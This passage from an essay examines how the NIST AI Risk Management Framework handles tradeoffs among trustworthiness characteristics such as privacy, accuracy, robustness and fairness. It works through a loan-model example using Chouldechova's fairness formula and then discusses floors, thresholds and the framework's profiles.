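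Later work avoided much of this loss. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Leonard Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with models that had already learned general visual features from other images, and used private training only for the final task. On four datasets, two of them medical, their accuracy was within a few percent of the best results without privacy. Their private medical models showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than models trained without privacy. However, the privacy guarantee does not cover people whose data was used in the initial training.

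Without that head start, the loss is still large. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained privately from the beginning with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2. Google judged it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee protects a single stretch of text rather than a person, so a fact that appears in many documents gets less protection. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, 2025) tell organizations to check what unit a guarantee protects as well as the value of $\varepsilon$. They also warn that noise can affect small groups more than large ones.

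The framework rightly identifies "data sparsity" as the condition under which privacy and accuracy conflict, but an organization should check for it within each group as well as across the whole dataset. A bank with a million customers may have only 50 from a particular community, and if privacy-preserving training made the model useless for them, its overall accuracy would barely change.

### Accuracy and robustness

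Accuracy and robustness both belong to "valid and reliable", so the tension between them lies within a single characteristic. Some patterns that predict well are easy to disturb. Loan applicants who list a long-standing phone number may be more likely to repay, for example, but anyone can lie about how long they have had a number. If the bank's model ignores that entry, it is harder to fool but slightly less accurate for honest applicants.

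In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues measured how training an image classifier to resist attack affects its accuracy. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and let an attacker change each pixel by a barely visible amount. A network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of the original images correctly, but only 3.5% of the altered ones. They then trained a network on altered images, searching at each step for the changes that would mislead it most. This network classified 87.3% of the original images correctly and 50.0% of the altered ones. A more thorough attack reduced its accuracy on altered images to 45.8%.

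By 2024 the tradeoff on this test was much smaller. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used larger networks and more training data, including synthetic images, to reach about 94% accuracy on original images and 74% on altered ones. They predicted that with further scaling, accuracy on altered images would level off at around 90%. They estimated that people would do no better, because some altered images no longer look like the object they originally showed.

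These experiments cover only part of what NIST means by robustness. A model that resists tiny changes to pixels may still fail when conditions change, as in a recession. Accuracy and robustness need not conflict when the change is natural. For example, training the bank's model on records from a past recession might help it in both good years and bad.

Similar tradeoffs arise in language models. One defense that NIST describes runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a user's prompt and combines the answers, which takes more computing and may make the answers worse. Removing harmful material from the training data can also make a model worse at recognizing such material. NIST also cites a proof that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them robustly, so a separate detector for attacks does not avoid the problem.

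Protecting the system around the model can involve a smaller tradeoff than making the model itself harder to fool. NIST suggests that designers limit the data and actions the model can reach, on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool it. This makes the system more secure without making the model less accurate, though it may make the system less useful.

### Can a system do well on everything at once?

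In its 2025 report, NIST concludes that it "may not be possible to simultaneously maximize" a system's performance on all these attributes. In his slides, Vassilev, the report's lead author, calls it "impossible". The report's wording fits the evidence better. Researchers have found many conflicts, but nobody has shown that every system must face one, and some of the measured conflicts have shrunk over time.

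The report adds a tension between explainability and resistance to attack, which the framework does not name. The OpenAI experiment shows one way it can arise. One of the circuits judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a very long list would dilute the average and used one to fool the model. The same trick worked on ordinary models of similar capability. Such an insight could help an attacker break a model as well as help a developer repair one.

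NIST recommends comparing systems by Pareto optimality. A system is Pareto optimal if no available change would improve one attribute without harming another. If such a change exists, the developer should make it. The 2017 image classifier was far from optimal by later standards, because the 2024 one did better on both original and altered images. So an apparent tradeoff sometimes means only that a better method exists.

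This is why NIST advises developers to test all the attributes together whenever they add a new defense. Such testing takes more resources and may not show which model is better, as when one is more accurate and another is more robust.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the draft successor to the 2025 report, is open for comments until December 18. NIST says the draft focuses on attacks on agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. NIST does not mention tradeoffs in its announcement.

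Developers of language models often change several characteristics in a single round of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested the effect of this training on toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. The training did not reliably make the models more trustworthy, and often made them worse on some measures.

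Those models are now old, so the results are more useful as a reason to test each new model than as a guide to how current ones behave. The results also do not prove that the five properties conflict. People who choose the more helpful answer may never think about privacy, and a model cannot learn a preference that is missing from its training data. Li and colleagues propose a method for estimating how individual training examples affect each measure. If a developer could remove the examples that harm privacy without weakening the other properties, the harm would have come from the choice of data rather than from a tradeoff between the properties.

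## How does the framework say a tradeoff should be settled, and is that enough?

NIST writes that analysis can show that a tradeoff exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. The resolution depends on "the values at play in the relevant context" and should be "both transparent and appropriately justifiable". NIST therefore gives organizations a procedure but leaves the choice to them.

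NIST does not set out the procedure in one place. The copy of the Core in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) has 72 numbered items, and none mentions tradeoffs. The word appears only in the introduction to the Measure function, where NIST describes measurement as a "traceable basis" for managers' decisions. Most of the detail is in the Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for each item and, like the framework, is voluntary.

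### From Map to Manage

The table below compares the wording in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) with the suggestions on the *Map*, *Measure* and *Manage* pages of NIST's Playbook.

| Item | What the Core asks for | What the Playbook adds |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | Determine and document risk tolerances | Set a maximum risk above which not to deploy the system; analyze and document tradeoffs |
| Measure 1.1 | Choose metrics, starting with the most significant risks; document what you will not or cannot measure | Set acceptable limits for performance; justify anything left unmeasured |
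| Measure 2.5 to 2.11 | Evaluate the seven characteristics, with one item for each | Use suggested tests for each; for fairness, define an acceptable difference between groups |
| Manage 1.1 | Decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed | Weigh risks against benefits; reassess tradeoffs regularly |
| Manage 2.1 | Consider the resources needed and any alternatives that don't use AI | Balance tradeoffs in light of the organization's principles and society's values, after consulting independent experts and community groups |

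The advantage of this order is that the organization sets its limits before it sees its results. If the bank decides in advance that its model may wrongly flag at most 10% of the good payers in any group, it can't quietly raise the limit when the result is 15%. But NIST allows organizations to perform the functions in any order, so a bank could test first and then choose a limit the model already meets.

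Measure 1.1 also matters because a characteristic that nobody measures can be sacrificed in every tradeoff without anyone noticing. Recording that it wasn't measured, and why, at least gives a reviewer something to question.

Measure 2.5 to 2.11 are less helpful for tradeoffs, since each covers a single characteristic. NIST warns that addressing the characteristics individually will not make a system trustworthy. Nobody has to compare the results until the Manage stage, when the developers may already have built the model. The bank would do better to test several candidate models and compare all their results. Managers could then choose among the models instead of accepting or rejecting a single one.

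The rules on who takes part are also weak. NIST suggests keeping deployment decisions independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests, which is hard for a bank that has already paid for its model. Under Measure 1.3 in the Core, an organization consults outside experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a bank that tolerates more risk may consult fewer of the people exposed to that risk.

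### When two measures of fairness conflict

The loan example shows why better measurement can't settle every tradeoff. Suppose the bank tests its model on two groups of applicants with different default rates. Four quantities matter for each group:

- $p$ is the share of applicants who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would default.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters the model fails to flag.
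- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers the model wrongly flags.

Alexandra Chouldechova showed how they are related in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), which NIST lists among the Playbook's references on fairness:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \times (1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

The formula can be derived by counting flags. Among $N$ applicants, the model correctly flags $Np(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ defaulters. For each correct flag, it wrongly flags $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ good payers. The FPR is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of good payers, $N(1-p)$.

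Here are the results for 1,000 applicants in each group if the PPV is 0.5 and the FNR is 0.4 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 200 | 100 |
| Good payers | 800 | 900 |
| Defaulters flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Good payers flagged | 120 | 60 |
| FPR | 15% | 6.7% |

The bank can argue that the model is fair because half of the flagged applicants in each group would default, so a flag means the same thing in both. A good payer in Group A can argue, with equally accurate numbers, that the model is unfair because it is more than twice as likely to flag them as a good payer in Group B.

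Whether the model passes therefore depends on the choice of metric. NIST gives four examples of general fairness metrics. Three compare rates between groups, and the model fails all three if the bank refuses everyone it flags. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, which here are 76% and 88%. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, which are 85% and 93.3%. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default. The fourth example is a statistical hypothesis test, which would find the 12-point gap in approval rates too large to put down to chance with 1,000 applicants in each group. But the ratio of the two overall approval rates is 0.86, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule of thumb used in hiring. Equal PPV, the bank's defense, isn't among NIST's examples, though NIST doesn't present the list as complete.

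A better model would reduce the harm without removing the conflict. If the PPV rose to 0.8 in both groups, the FPRs would fall to 3.75% and 1.7%. The model would flag far fewer good payers, but the FPR in Group A would still be 2.25 times the FPR in Group B. As long as the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, that ratio depends only on the default rates. The FPRs can then be equal only if the default rates are equal or the model never flags a good payer.

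The bank might instead raise the threshold for flagging people in Group A until only 6.7% of the group's good payers are flagged. If the PPV stayed at 0.5, the model would then catch only 53 of the group's 200 defaulters, instead of 120. In practice the PPV would probably rise, so the bank would miss fewer defaulters than this, but a flag would no longer indicate the same chance of default in both groups. If the groups were defined by race or sex, separate thresholds would also probably count as disparate treatment under US law.

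A third option is to keep one threshold and have a second loan officer review every flag. If the reviewers cleared half of the good payers and none of the defaulters, the FPRs would fall to 7.5% and 3.3%. The bank would have to pay for 360 reviews per 2,000 applicants, and good payers in Group A would still be worse off than those in Group B.

Someone at the bank has to choose among these options and give reasons. A useful record would include the figures for each option, the reasons for rejecting those not chosen, the name of the person who decided, and a date for reviewing the decision. NIST doesn't specify whether applicants should be able to see this record. Without access to it, a refused applicant might learn the principal reasons for the refusal but not that the bank had chosen between two ideas of fairness.

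### Weakest link or balance?

NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its "weakest characteristics", but also tells organizations to balance the characteristics. These ideas can lead to different decisions. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the bank could score two models from 0 to 1 on a common scale:

| | Accuracy | Privacy | Fairness | Lowest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
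| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

A weakest-link rule favors Model 2, and a simple average favors Model 1. A weighted average would favor Model 2 only if fairness had more than half the weight.

Under the weakest-link rule, a model that scored 0.5 on everything would tie with Model 1, despite being worse on two characteristics and better on none. The rule is also easy to game, because NIST says that all seven characteristics rarely apply in every setting. If the bank decided that fairness didn't apply to its model, Model 1's lowest score would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The main protection against this is the Playbook's suggestion that organizations justify what they leave unmeasured.

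Setting floors is a reasonable way to reconcile the two ideas. The bank would decide the worst result it would accept on each characteristic, reject any model that fell below a floor, and balance the characteristics only among the remaining models. This fits much of the framework. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition, requires organizations to demonstrate safety before deployment, and calls a highly secure but unfair system undesirable. Floors also don't need a common scale, so the bank can set one as a percentage of good payers flagged and another as a value of $\varepsilon$, the measure of privacy loss in differential privacy.

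However, someone still has to decide how high to set the floors. With a floor of 0.6 on every characteristic, the bank would reject Model 1. With a floor of 0.4, both models would pass, and the bank would choose Model 1 for its higher average.

A set of floors can also be impossible for the available models to meet. Suppose the bank insists on an FNR of at most 40% and an FPR of at most 10% in each group. By Chouldechova's formula, the PPV in Group A would have to be at least 60%, but the bank's model has a PPV of only 50%. The bank would then have to find a better model, relax a limit and explain why, or do without a model. The developers can still use this result to see how much they need to improve the model.

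### Should NIST set thresholds?

One objection is that NIST provides neither thresholds nor a general rule for deciding which characteristic comes first. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". One bank could accept a model with a false positive rate of 15% for Group A, another could reject the same model, and both could truthfully say they had followed the framework.

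Better records only partly answer this objection. Tech Policy Press' *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* argues that documentation will improve accountability and help organizations prepare for external audits. An auditor could use the records to check that the bank had set a limit and kept to it, but would need some other standard to judge whether the limit was acceptable. NIST's Metrology Center, an online collection of measurement methods organized by characteristic, doesn't provide that standard either. It can help the bank find a way to measure fairness, but NIST doesn't endorse the methods it lists or determine whether they are suitable.

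The case for leaving thresholds out is that the framework is voluntary and covers every sector. A false positive rate of 15% might be unacceptable for refusing loans but reasonable for an initial cancer screening, where a false alarm leads to another scan and a missed tumor can be fatal. NIST tells organizations to follow the existing rules of their sector or profession, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where no such rules exist. It also concedes that where people can't yet agree on how to specify tolerances, a risk management framework may not be "readily applicable".

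NIST puts risks of serious injury or death first, and says an organization should stop developing or deploying a system if severe harm is already occurring or the risks are catastrophic. For less extreme cases, it suggests prioritizing physical safety, legal liabilities, regulatory compliance, and negative impacts on individuals, groups or society. The last category is so broad that it covers almost any tradeoff the bank might face. Leaking an applicant's financial information and wrongly refusing a loan both harm individuals, and NIST doesn't rank one above the other.

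The defense is convincing for numerical thresholds but weaker for the procedure. NIST could ask organizations in every sector to set their limits before testing, record the options they rejected, and tell affected people how they settled a tradeoff. NIST wouldn't need to know what error rate is acceptable in lending or medicine to ask for this. These steps would make it harder for an organization to choose the most profitable option first and write the justification later.

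### How profiles narrow the choice

A profile can be more specific than the framework because it covers one technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST approved on July 25, 2024, identifies twelve risks, including confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods), data privacy and information security, and links them to the trustworthiness characteristics (NIST, 2024). According to the AI Alliance, an association of technology companies and research institutions, each of the profile's suggested actions has its own identifier, belongs to an item in the Core, and comes with a list of the risks it addresses.

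A company building a chatbot can start from the twelve risks instead of working out what "valid and reliable" means for generated text. But the profile doesn't settle how much usefulness the company should give up to reduce confabulation. If the company has the chatbot withhold low-confidence answers, it will make fewer false statements but also give fewer correct answers.

NIST is planning a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, that could narrow the choice further. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) propose helping operators communicate their trustworthiness requirements to developers and others in the supply chain. They list stringent needs that the profile should address, including deterministic behavior (the same input always produces the same output), explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. They also plan to cover tradeoffs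 specific to infrastructure.

Operators who state these requirements before buying a system are in effect setting floors. A grid operator could require that control pass to a simple, predictable controller whenever the AI system fails, and suppliers could compete on accuracy within that constraint. The operator would make the choice openly instead of inheriting the balance a developer chose for other customers. The bank could likewise write its limits on false positives and false negatives into its vendor contract. However, Sheh and Stanley's April 7 note is only a proposal and contains no numerical requirements.

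### Is there a worked example?

NIST doesn't describe any organization that has used these steps to settle a tradeoff in the Playbook's guidance on them, so it's hard to judge how well the procedure works or whether it changes decisions.

The Playbook's reading list includes papers about an earlier case that followed a similar process, though for published statistics rather than an AI system. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect people's answers to the 2020 census, which made some of the published figures less accurate. The Bureau released trial versions of the data and asked users for comments. Many replied that the figures were too inaccurate for their purposes. In June 2021, a committee of senior officials set $\varepsilon$ at 19.61 for the data used to draw voting districts, up from 12.2 in that April's trial version. The higher value made the figures more accurate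 but weakened the formal privacy guarantee. Outsiders knew what the committee had chosen and could compare the result with the earlier trial, even if they disagreed with the decision.
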